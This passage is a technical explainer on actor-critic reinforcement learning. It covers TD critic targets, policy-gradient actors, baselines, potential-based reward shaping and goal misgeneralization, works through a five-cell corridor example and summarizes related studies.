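# Why temporal-difference critics and policy-gradient actors can learn different objectives

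## How an actor-critic agent is trained

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and from time to time receives a number called the reward, which measures how well it is doing. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward. An actor-critic agent contains two functions that learn from the same experience. The actor, or policy, gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it alone determines what the agent does. The critic predicts how much reward the agent will collect from then on. In modern systems both are usually neural networks, sometimes with shared layers. The best-known actor-critic algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and developers have since used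 it for robots, games and language models.

The same rewards shape both the actor and the critic, but the two can still favour different outcomes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found this in a trained actor and critic once the game's surroundings changed. What each is trained to do helps explain how this can happen.

### States, returns and values

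A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, illustrates most of what follows. The agent can step left or right, and a left step in cell 1 leaves it where it is. A coin lies in cell 5, beside the wall that closes the corridor. Stepping into cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other step earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a very similar line of five states to show why the discount matters. With γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value. With γ =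 1, stepping away from the goal looks as good as stepping towards it, because the agent can always get there eventually, whereas γ = 0.9 favours the shortest path.

Three quantities describe how good a situation is, and all of them depend on the policy the agent follows:

- V(s), the value of a state, is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy from there.
- Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.
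- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average in that state.

Under a policy that always steps right, cell 4 has a value of 1 because the coin is one step away. Cell 3 has a value of 0.9 because the reward arrives one step later, and the value falls by the same factor with each further step back down the corridor. A single step left only delays the reward, because the agent then goes back to stepping right.

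| Cell | V(s) | Q(s, right) | Q(s, left) | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The action gap is the difference in expected return between the best action and the next best. In cell 3, the best action has an expected return of 0.9. Going left leads to cell 2, whose value of 0.81 is discounted to 0.729, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171.

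If the policy instead chooses left or right with equal probability at every step, in the same corridor with the same reward, the values of cells 1 to 4 fall to about 0.275, 0.336, 0.472 and 0.712, because the agent wanders and reaches the coin late. A critic that predicts 0.472 for cell 3 is therefore correct for this policy, but its prediction would be far too low for the policy that always moves right. The critic learns to predict the return that the current policy will earn with whatever mistakes it still makes, which is easy to forget when people describe the critic as a measure of "how good" a state is.

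### The policy gradient theorem

The actor has adjustable parameters, θ. Training should move them in a direction that raises J(θ), the expected return from the starting state. This direction is hard to compute because changing the policy changes both the actions the agent takes and the states it later reaches. The effect on states depends on the environment's dynamics, which the algorithm usually does not know.

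Sutton, McAllester and colleagues removed this difficulty in 1999, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Their policy gradient theorem states that

∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a).

Here π(a|s) is the probability the actor gives to action a in state s, and ∇ stands for the direction and rate of change as θ changes. The weight d(s) counts how often the agent meets state s under its current policy, with later visits discounted. The formula contains no term for the change in d(s). An algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient by running the policy, seeing which states come up, and averaging

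∇log π(a|s) · Q(s,a)

over the actions the agent took, with the discounting of later visits built into the average. (Practical implementations often leave that discounting out.) The logarithm corrects for the fact that frequent actions turn up more often in the sample. Sutton and colleagues also showed that adding any function of the state alone to Q leaves the gradient unchanged. That allows an algorithm to use the advantage A(s,a) in place of Q(s,a), as PPO and most of its relatives do.

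The policy gradient theorem is stated in terms of true action values. In practice, the algorithm doesn't have the true Q or A, so it uses a critic to estimate them.

### One pass through the training loop

Training repeats a short cycle thousands of times. At the start of each cycle, the agent acts under its current policy while the algorithm records states, actions and rewards. In PPO, several copies of the policy run in parallel for a fixed number of steps, and their combined data forms one batch.

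The algorithm then works out, for each step in the batch, a target for the critic and an advantage estimate for the actor. Both draw on the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

In this formula, V is the critic's prediction, which may be wrong. The first two terms form a new estimate of the return from state sₜ, using one observed reward and the critic's prediction for the next state. The last term is the old estimate. Using the critic's own prediction in a training target is called bootstrapping. If the step ended the episode, the algorithm sets the prediction for the next state to zero because no more rewards follow.

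In the simplest version, the critic's target is rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) and the TD error is the advantage estimate. PPO usually estimates the advantage by combining the TD errors of several successive steps.

The algorithm then updates the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and their targets. It updates the actor by following ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) multiplied by the advantage estimate, which makes the action more probable if the estimate is positive and less probable if it is negative. PPO makes several passes over the batch and limits how much its objective can gain from moving the policy away from the one that collected the data. Then it discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

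For example, suppose the actor still chooses left or right with equal probability in every cell, the critic predicts this policy's values correctly, and the agent is in cell 3. If the agent steps right, the TD error is 0.9 × 0.712 − 0.472, or about +0.169. If it steps left, the TD error is 0.9 × 0.336 − 0.472, or about −0.169.

If each update moves the critic's prediction a tenth of the way to the target, a right step raises the prediction for cell 3 from 0.472 to 0.489 and a left step lowers it to 0.455. The two steps are equally likely, so the prediction stays the same on average, as it should when it is already correct.

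The actor responds differently from the critic to the same two TD errors. Suppose the actor has one preference score for each action in cell 3, both starting at zero, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a step size of 1, a right step raises the probability of going right from 0.5 to about 0.54, because the agent did better than expected. A left step from the same starting scores also raises it to about 0.54, because the agent did worse than expected and the update makes left less likely. The actor's two updates add up while the critic's cancel, because the actor responds to how the error varies with the action and the critic responds to the average error in a state.

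Once the actor favors moving right, the agent reaches the coin sooner and the true values rise. The critic's estimates are now out of date, and training starts to correct them. But the critic's predictions also help change the actor's policy, so throughout training the critic is learning the values of a policy that keeps changing.

The actor's update also keeps the actor and critic separate by treating the advantage estimate as a fixed number, even though the critic helped to produce it. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists letting the actor's gradient flow back through that estimate into the critic as a common programming error. The same textbook describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument". If errors in the critic make the advantages consistently wrong, the actor will learn the wrong behaviour quite efficiently.

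### Acting without the critic

To choose an action, a PPO agent feeds the state into the actor, which outputs a list of probabilities, and draws an action from them. The critic's prediction plays no part in the choice. The prediction alone would not help much, because this kind of critic produces one number per state, and the agent would need to know which state each action leads to before it could compare actions. Some other agents, such as those trained by Q-learning, do choose actions by comparing learned values. If the actor and critic share layers, training the critic can still change the features the actor relies on. Schulman and colleagues shared no parameters between the two in their simulated robotics tests.

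Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, observed that developers who trained a language model with PPO usually kept the actor and discarded the critic. To use the critic while generating text, they had to add a search procedure that tries out possible continuations and scores the unfinished text with the critic's predictions. On a task that required cheerful continuations of gloomy openings, or the reverse, the combination succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the same actor alone. Picking the best of 50 finished texts by the critic's score brought little or no gain, which suggests that the search mattered a good deal. The improvement with search shows that an actor can leave unused a lot of what its critic could contribute. It doesn't prove that the two learned different objectives, since looking ahead can improve an actor's choices even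 when they agree.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that used a critic's preferences to train the actor. At each step of 500 games, a policy proposed four actions. The researchers used the critic and a world model, which predicts the results of an action, to select the preferred proposal. They then used these preferences from 8,042 decision points to update the policy with PPO, without any task reward. The updated policy kept its improvement when it played without the world model or the critic, because whatever the critic had contributed was now in the actor's parameters.

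### Two meanings of "objective"

An "objective" in machine learning is often the formula that training is meant to minimize or maximize. In this sense the actor and critic have different objectives from the start, because the critic's formula is its squared prediction error and the actor's is an expression built from action probabilities and advantages.

"Objective" can also mean the outcome that a trained function's outputs favour, and this second meaning is the one that matters for behaviour in unfamiliar situations. For an actor, this is the outcome its actions tend to bring about. A critic takes no actions, so the only sensible equivalent is the kind of state to which it assigns its highest predictions. Researchers can't determine this kind of objective from the training formula, so they have to test the trained network.

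Langosco and colleagues draw a related distinction for whole agents. The intended objective is the reward that the designers trained the agent on, and the behavioural objective is the reward that the agent appears to pursue in a new environment. The two can differ when training contains a proxy, a feature or outcome that is correlated with reward during training but may not be later. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still navigated skilfully to that corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, unlike in the more familiar problem of a badly designed reward.

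A proxy in the training data makes such a failure possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training and different behaviour elsewhere, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. Which goal the agent learns then depends on which is easier for it to learn, given its network and training method.

Agents can learn consistent preferences between objects even when nothing in the training formula requires them to. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, with only one object in each maze. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, a choice the agents had never faced in training. A single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would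 reach more often in about 90% of the pairings held back for testing. These tests measured where the agents went, so they are evidence about the actors but do not show what the critics would have favoured.

In the corridor, "go right" and "reach the end wall" are proxies for "get the coin", because all three goals lead to the same action in every cell during training. Predictions that rise from 0.729 in cell 1 to 1 in cell 4 could equally come from a critic that responds to the distance to the coin, the distance to the wall or the position along the corridor.

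Suppose that after training the coin is moved to cell 2, a gap in the end wall leads to new cells 6 and 7, and the agent starts in cell 3. An agent that seeks the coin should step left. An actor that has learned to go right will walk through the gap to cell 7, while a critic that responds to nearness to the wall will give its highest prediction in cell 5. Both the actor and the critic would have fitted every step in the original corridor.

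## What the critic learns from bootstrapped reward targets

The critic's training target for each state is a substitute for the true expected return from that state, which is unknown. The algorithm builds this target from the rewards the agent collected and, usually, from the critic's own predictions.

### Three kinds of target

The Monte Carlo target is the return the agent collected from the state to the end of the episode. The one-step TD target, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), keeps only the first observed reward and bootstraps the rest from the critic's value estimate for the next state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that an algorithm can compute the one-step target immediately but must wait for the episode to end to compute the Monte Carlo target.

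An algorithm can also observe n rewards before it switches to a prediction:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

The λ-return is a weighted average of these n-step targets, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ)(Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …)

If the episode ends after a few steps, the λ-return puts all the remaining weight on the full observed return. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step target and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo target. Many PPO implementations train the critic on λ-returns, usually with the same λ they use for the actor's advantage estimates.

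Monte Carlo targets are correct on average but noisy. In the corridor, when the agent chooses left or right with equal probability, the return from cell 3 has a standard deviation of about 0.33, because the agent sometimes walks straight to the coin and sometimes wanders for a long time. The one-step target for cell 3 takes two values, 0.302 after a left step and 0.641 after a right step, and has a standard deviation of about 0.17. But those values are correct only if the critic's estimates for cells 2 and 4 are correct. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which TD estimates are biased but often have lower variance.

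### How value spreads back from the coin

Suppose the agent always steps right, the critic starts with a prediction of 0 in every cell, and each update moves a prediction halfway to its one-step target. In the first episode, the steps out of cells 1, 2 and 3 give no reward and lead to cells with a prediction of 0, so their targets are 0. The step out of cell 4 reaches the coin, so its target is 1 and the prediction for cell 4 rises to 0.5.

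In the second episode, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 still gives no reward, but its target is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the prediction for cell 3 rises to 0.225. In the third episode, the target for cell 2 is 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.203, and its prediction rises to 0.101. The prediction for cell 1 doesn't change until the fourth episode.

| Cell | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 | After episode 4 | Correct value |
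|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.253 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.619 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 1 |

With Monte Carlo targets, the coin would raise the prediction for every cell in the first episode. The target for cell 1 would be 0.729, and its prediction would rise to 0.365. With λ = 0.8, the target for cell 1 in that episode would be 0.373, about half the correct value, because nearly half of the weight falls on predictions that are still zero.

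Errors spread by the same route. If the critic's prediction for cell 4 is too high by 0.2, the one-step target for cell 3 is too high by 0.18. The resulting error in cell 3 then raises the target for cell 2, and this continues until enough observed rewards have corrected the prediction for cell 4.

### Holding the target fixed

The one-step target depends on the critic's own parameters, because it includes V(sₜ₊₁). The algorithm nevertheless treats it as a constant. It computes the number y = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) and then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce ½(y − V(sₜ))². This gives the update

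θ ← θ + α δₜ ∇V(sₜ),

where α is the step size and δₜ is the TD error. The full gradient would replace ∇V(sₜ) with ∇V(sₜ) − γ∇V(sₜ₊₁), to account for the effect of θ on the target. Researchers call the shorter version a semi-gradient.

The second episode in the corridor shows why the omission helps. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 produced a TD error of 0.45. The full gradient would have raised the prediction for cell 3 by 0.225 and lowered the prediction for cell 4 by about 0.2, because both changes reduce the error. But the agent had found the coin next to cell 4, so there was no reason to lower that prediction. The semi-gradient changes only the prediction for the earlier cell, and information about reward flows back from later states to earlier ones. Semi-gradient methods also typically learn significantly faster, according to lecture notes from McGill University (2022).

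The disadvantage is that the updates don't steadily reduce any one measure of error. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, explain that TD steps are not gradients of any fixed loss function. If they were, the derivative of the expected step would be a symmetric matrix, which it typically is not. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, found that noise from sampling a limited number of episodes made the value error plateau, unlike in ordinary gradient descent.

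When the critic is a neural network, the target stays fixed for only one update. Predictions for different states share parameters, so raising the prediction for one state can also raise the prediction for the next state, which raises the target for the next update. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes this feedback in Q-learning as a source of overestimated values.

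### Where linear TD training ends

The clearest theory concerns linear critics, which describe each state with a fixed list of numbers, called features, and predict its value as a weighted sum of those features, with learned weights. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD training of such a critic converges under certain conditions. The policy must stay fixed, the training states must come from following that policy, the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, and no feature may be a linear combination of the others. Their proof covers processes that run forever, but they noted that the ideas carry over to episodes that end.

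The predictions at the end of training satisfy the projected Bellman equation (written here for λ = 0):

V = ΠTV

The operator T replaces the prediction for each state with its expected one-step target, E[r + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state. The result may be a function that no choice of weights can produce, so the projection Π replaces it with the closest function that the features can represent, measured by squared error with more weight on frequently visited states. Training ends at the set of predictions that applying T and then Π leaves unchanged. Only one such set exists because T shrinks the distance between any two sets of predictions to at most γ times its original size, and Π never increases it.

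This end point is generally not the best prediction the features allow. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter conference paper, give the bound

error of the TD solution ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest possible error,

where both errors are averages over the states the policy visits. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 10 for λ = 0, 2.8 for λ = 0.8 and 1 for λ = 1. For λ = 0 there is a tighter factor, 1/√(1 − γ²), which Bhandari and colleagues quote and which comes to about 2.3. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy took their bound as a strong hint that a higher λ gives more accurate predictions, but they also pointed to many experiments in which a λ below 1 learned faster.

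A crude critic for the corridor shows the gap. Suppose its only feature is the cell number, so that its prediction is a single weight times 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the agent always steps right. The best weight is about 0.302, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.259. One-step TD settles on a weight of 0.333 and an error of 0.273, which is only about 5% larger and far inside the bound. If the features can represent the correct values exactly, the smallest possible error is zero and TD finds them.

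These guarantees don't extend to the critics in modern agents, because a neural network learns its features during training and an actor-critic agent also changes its policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear critic whose predictions grow without limit under TD training. They described it as "a warning rather than a ban", because the example was contrived and they did not know whether the same could happen with neural networks. Some networks behave almost linearly because their parameters barely move from their starting values. For these networks, *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (2019) shows that TD has a fixed point close to the best linear model around the starting values. The result doesn't cover networks that learn new features during training.

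Even for a linear critic, the bound covers only the states the policy visits. It does not constrain the critic's predictions in a corridor where the coin has moved, and we need those predictions to tell whether the critic has learned to follow the reward.

### Why the correct reward can still train a critic on a proxy

Reward enters the critic's training directly. *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) gives the general form of the TD target as an immediate-reward term plus a transformed estimate for the next state. If the designers changed the reward halfway through training, the targets would change with the next batch and the critic would start to correct its estimates.

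The reward is part of the critic's training target but never its input, so the critic need not represent the true reward. Its input is the state, and training reinforces any feature of the state that helps predict the return. Once training stops, the critic gets no new targets, and its predictions depend entirely on the features it learned to use.

A linear critic for the corridor could use two features, nearness to the coin and nearness to the end of the corridor. Each equals 1 when the agent is one step away and is multiplied by 0.9 for every further step. During training the coin is always at the end, so the two features are identical in every cell, and both match the correct values for an agent that always steps right. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 therefore gives a TD error of zero on every step. The convergence theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the features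 are linearly independent. Without that condition, TD still determines the predictions in the training corridor, but many different weights can produce them.

Details unrelated to the reward determine which critic training produces. If both weights start at zero, every update changes them equally and they end at 0.5 each. If the network's input represents nearness to the end with numbers three times as large, that feature's weight also grows three times as fast, and the feature ends up supplying 90% of every prediction. If the coin moves to cell 2 after training, it is one step from cell 3 and two steps from cell 4, so a reward-tracking critic should give cell 3 the higher prediction.

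| Share of the prediction from the coin | Share from the end of the corridor | Prediction for cell 3 | Prediction for cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.91 | 0.99 |

All three critics had access to the correct reward on every training step and fitted it perfectly. Using Monte Carlo targets instead would not help, because they are also the same whichever feature the critic uses. It would help to place the coin elsewhere in some episodes, so that the two features differ. A critic that relied on the end of the corridor would then make errors that only the coin feature could remove.

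### How TD-trained networks generalize

A real network has thousands of possible features, and the training method influences how far each update spreads to other states. Researchers call this spread interference. In Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, the interference between states x and y is

δ(x) δ(y) ∇V(x)·∇V(y).

If the loss gradients at states x and y have a positive inner product, a small update at x also improves the prediction at y. Similar states usually have similar value gradients, so the sign of this product tends to depend on whether the two TD errors have the same sign. Take a path with no rewards and no discounting on which the critic predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The TD error at each step is +1, so raising one prediction also helps nearby ones. If the critic predicts 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors alternate between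 +1 and −1, and an update that spreads to nearby states makes half of their predictions worse. Bengio and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping often creates this alternating pattern, because each target contains the critic's own uneven errors.

Bengio and colleagues trained agents to identify images while seeing only part of each one. The agent started with a window of 8 by 8 pixels and could move the window or guess the answer. Among agents that learned values by TD from enough data, weaker interference went with a larger gap between training and test performance. Among ordinary image classifiers, weaker interference went with a smaller gap. On three Atari games, training a network on fixed targets improved its predictions for states up to about ten steps before or after the one in the update. With Q-learning, the improvement at nearby states was more than ten times smaller. In one of the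 games, gradients at neighbouring states became more alike as λ approached 1 and the targets relied less on bootstrapping, which fits the idea that bootstrapping is responsible. Bengio and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis and did not claim a full explanation.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, derived one possible cause. For a critic that stores a separate number for each state, they split the error into patterns across states. With Monte Carlo targets, every pattern shrinks at the same rate. With one-step TD, a pattern shrinks at the rate 1 − γe, where e is 1 for an error equal in all states and −1 for one that changes sign at every step. With γ = 0.9, these rates are 0.1 and 1.9, so TD removes the alternating error 19 times as fast as the constant one. A network trained this way fits sharp local differences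 early and the broad shape of the value function late. Lyle and colleagues argue that this order pushes the network towards memorizing states one by one.

To test this, they measured how closely a network's updates resembled those of a lookup table, in which changing one entry leaves all others alone. Q-learning networks became more like lookup tables during training on Atari games with frequent rewards, but networks trained without reward did not.

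They also compared actors and critics on Procgen, a benchmark of games with randomly generated levels, using ten training levels per game. When the critic had its own network and learned only from TD errors, its updates were the most table-like early in training in every game. The actors' updates were the least table-like early on and became more table-like than the critic's only later, if at all. An actor and critic can therefore generalize differently while learning from the same experience, although these measurements used only observations from the training levels.

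Lyle and colleagues then trained fresh networks to imitate finished PPO actors. In several games, the copies did markedly better than the originals on new levels. This may be because the copies received no TD gradients, but they also learned from fixed targets, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

More recent work suggests that the choice between temporal-difference and Monte Carlo targets may matter less for large networks. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) tested whether agents could combine fragments of experience to solve longer tasks. Critics trained on Monte Carlo targets could do this too, contrary to a common belief, and making the critic larger reduced the generalization gap for both methods.

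None of these experiments measured which features a critic relies on. Weak interference limits how far a critic generalizes what it learned in training, whether about the coin or the end of the corridor. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that a network needs some interference to extrapolate, but may extrapolate incorrectly even when interference is strong. To find out which features a critic relies on, researchers have to change one feature of a state and see whether the prediction changes.

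### A critic that uses inventory to measure progress

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this with a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 only the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, so the return still available falls as the game goes on. It also gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. The agent has no memory of what it has done, but it can see its inventory of tools and materials, which tends to fill up as it completes achievements.

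Naderi and colleagues recorded 10,000 games. They took one observation from a fifth of the way through each game and another from four-fifths of the way through, then swapped the two inventories and left everything else unchanged. In 89.06% of the games, the critic predicted a lower value for both observations when they contained the late inventory. The critic had apparently learned to treat a full inventory as a sign that little reward was left.

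Relying on the inventory works well in ordinary play because the agent usually gets its tools by completing achievements. But the inventory is only a proxy for the achievements already claimed. If a new player started with a full set of tools, every unclaimed achievement would still give a reward, and many would be easier to reach, so a lower prediction would be wrong. Naderi and colleagues did not measure the returns from their altered states, but they warn that relying on inventory can distort the critic's predictions when other features matter more.

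The same critic had also learned specific rules about reward. An agent in Crafter needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 95.61% of 3,483 test states, the critic predicted the highest value for the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe, above the versions that lacked one or both. It did the same for iron and a stone pickaxe in 87.67% of cases. In 99.31% of cases, it valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, above an unripe one. These states all came from just before a successful collection, so the results only cover rewards the agent was about to get. A critic can evidently track the reward closely in some respects and rely on a proxy in others.

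These results come from a single training run, with λ = 0.8 for the advantage estimates, and concern only the critic. Naderi and colleagues did not test how swapping the inventories affected the actor's choices, so the experiment does not show whether the actor had come to depend on the same proxy.

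## What information about reward reaches the actor

The critic's targets contain the reward, but reward reaches the actor only through the number that multiplies each ∇log π(a|s). Before multiplying, the algorithm usually subtracts the critic's prediction for the state from that number, which removes some of the information about reward.

### Why a baseline cancels on average

A baseline b(s) is a quantity that does not depend on the action and that the algorithm subtracts from the return before it updates the actor. The usual choice is the critic's prediction V(s). The update after action a in state s is then proportional to

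(Q(s,a) − b(s)) ∇log π(a|s).

To find the baseline's average effect, take the part that contains it, leaving out the minus sign, and average over the actions the policy might choose:

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇(Σₐ π(a|s)) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

The first step replaces π∇log π with ∇π and moves b(s) outside the sum because it is the same for every action. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Statisticians call ∇log π the score function, and textbooks often state this result as "the score function averages to zero."

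The proof holds even if the baseline is inaccurate, because any number fixed before the agent draws its action leaves the expected update unchanged.

To check this, suppose the actor steps right with probability 0.8 in cell 3 of the corridor and always steps right elsewhere. The expected return is then 0.9 after a right step from cell 3 and 0.696 after a left step, so the cell's value is 0.859. As before, the actor has one preference score for each action and a step size of 1. For the "right" preference, ∇log π is 0.2 after a right step and −0.8 after a left step.

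| Baseline | Change in "right" preference after a right step | Change after a left step | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | +0.180 | −0.557 | +0.033 |
| 0.859 (the cell's value) | +0.008 | +0.131 | +0.033 |
| 5 | −0.820 | +3.443 | +0.033 |

The average weights right steps by 0.8 and left steps by 0.2. A baseline of 5 leaves the average change the same, even though no return in the corridor exceeds 1.

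### Only differences between actions remain

The average change in the table equals

π(right) π(left) [Q(right) − Q(left)] = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.204 = 0.033.

With more than two actions, the expected change in the preference for action a is π(a|s)A(s,a). Adding the same amount to every return in a state does not alter this expected change. If both returns in cell 3 rose by 100, for example, the actor's expected update would stay the same, but a critic trained on those returns would have to raise its prediction by 100.

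Adding a constant to the reward for every step, however, changes the differences between actions, because it favours long episodes. With a bonus of 1 per step, an agent in cell 4 would get 2 for taking the coin, which ends the episode. If it walked back and forth forever, it would get 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An actor trained with this bonus would therefore learn to avoid the coin.

### Potential-based reward shaping

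Designers sometimes add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the potential to zero once the episode has ended. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to

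[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the potential of the starting state remains. Shaping therefore lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action, which is the same as subtracting a baseline. It lowers V(s) by the same amount, so every advantage stays the same, whatever the policy. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any extra reward without this form, there is some environment in which it changes which policies are best.

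Shaping can reverse the sign of the critic's predictions without affecting the actor's expected updates. Suppose the agent always steps right, and the designer sets each cell's potential Φ to twice the cell's original value, which gives 1.8 in cell 3 and 2 in cell 4. The reward for stepping right from cell 3 is still 0.9 × 2 − 1.8 = 0, but the reward for stepping onto the coin is now 1 − 2 = −1.

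| Cell | Value with the original reward | Value with the shaped reward | Advantage of a left step with either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | −0.729 | −0.073 |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.19 |

With the shaped reward, a perfectly accurate critic's predictions are lowest right beside the coin and highest at the far end of the corridor. The actor still learns to walk to the coin, because every left step has the same disadvantage as before. The states with the critic's highest predictions can therefore differ from those the actor heads for, even in a familiar environment with no proxy and no prediction error. Inferring a critic's objective from its highest predictions requires knowing how the designers wrote the reward.

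The TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is a shaped reward with the critic's prediction as the potential. If an algorithm sums the discounted TD errors to the end of an episode, the later predictions cancel and leave the observed return minus V(s). The critic is then only a baseline, so even large errors in its predictions leave the expected update correct. If the algorithm instead relies on a prediction for a later state, the critic's errors can differ between actions and bias the actor's update.

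### The same average step can lead to different policies

The proof compares baselines at one fixed policy. In training, each step the actor takes depends on the actions it happened to sample, not on the average over all actions, and changes which actions it is likely to sample next.

In the table for cell 3, a left step lowers the preference for going right by 0.557 when there is no baseline. Going left, the worse action, becomes more likely only because its return was positive. With the cell's value as the baseline, the same step makes going right more likely.

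In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested whether this affects the policy an agent ends up with. People usually justify baselines by arguing that they reduce the variance of the updates, so the researchers compared baselines that produce equal variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b\*, so b\* + ½ and b\* − ½ give updates with the same variance.

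One experiment compared a higher and a lower baseline on a bandit, a problem with a single state where each action gives an immediate reward. The three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the initial policy chose the best action less than 1% of the time. The actor learned by natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient that divides the update to each action's preference by that action's probability. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. With the lower one, some runs settled on the action with a reward of 0.7.

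When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, good or bad. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline has the opposite effect and keeps the actor trying alternatives, although learning can be slower.

In a simpler bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of −1 made even the worthless action seem to earn +1. The share of runs that settled on that action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. The same work also proved that the minimum-variance baseline can lead natural policy gradient to the wrong action, while a baseline between the best and second-best rewards leads it to the right one with probability 1, despite higher variance.

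Ordinary policy gradient is less prone to permanent failure, but the choice of baseline still matters. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports 20,000 simulations of a bandit with three actions and two equally likely versions of the rewards. After 1,000 updates, the average probability of the best action was 0.978 with the minimum-variance baseline and 0.9998 with the policy's value as the baseline. In 2.2% of the runs with the minimum-variance baseline, the second-best action still had the highest probability.

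Chung and colleagues also tried an environment with many states, a grid of four connected rooms. The agent started in one room, the two adjacent rooms held goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room held a goal worth 1. With lower baselines, the agent tended to get stuck on worse policies, and with the lowest baseline it failed to reach any goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the agent received more reward, but its policy stayed more random, so it did not fully converge to the best policy.

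The researchers calculated exact action values from the rules of the environment and used them for the updates in the four rooms, so critic errors cannot explain the failures. An actor can settle on a worse outcome even when every action value it learns from is correct, because its early choices determine which values it receives.

### How quickly an actor commits

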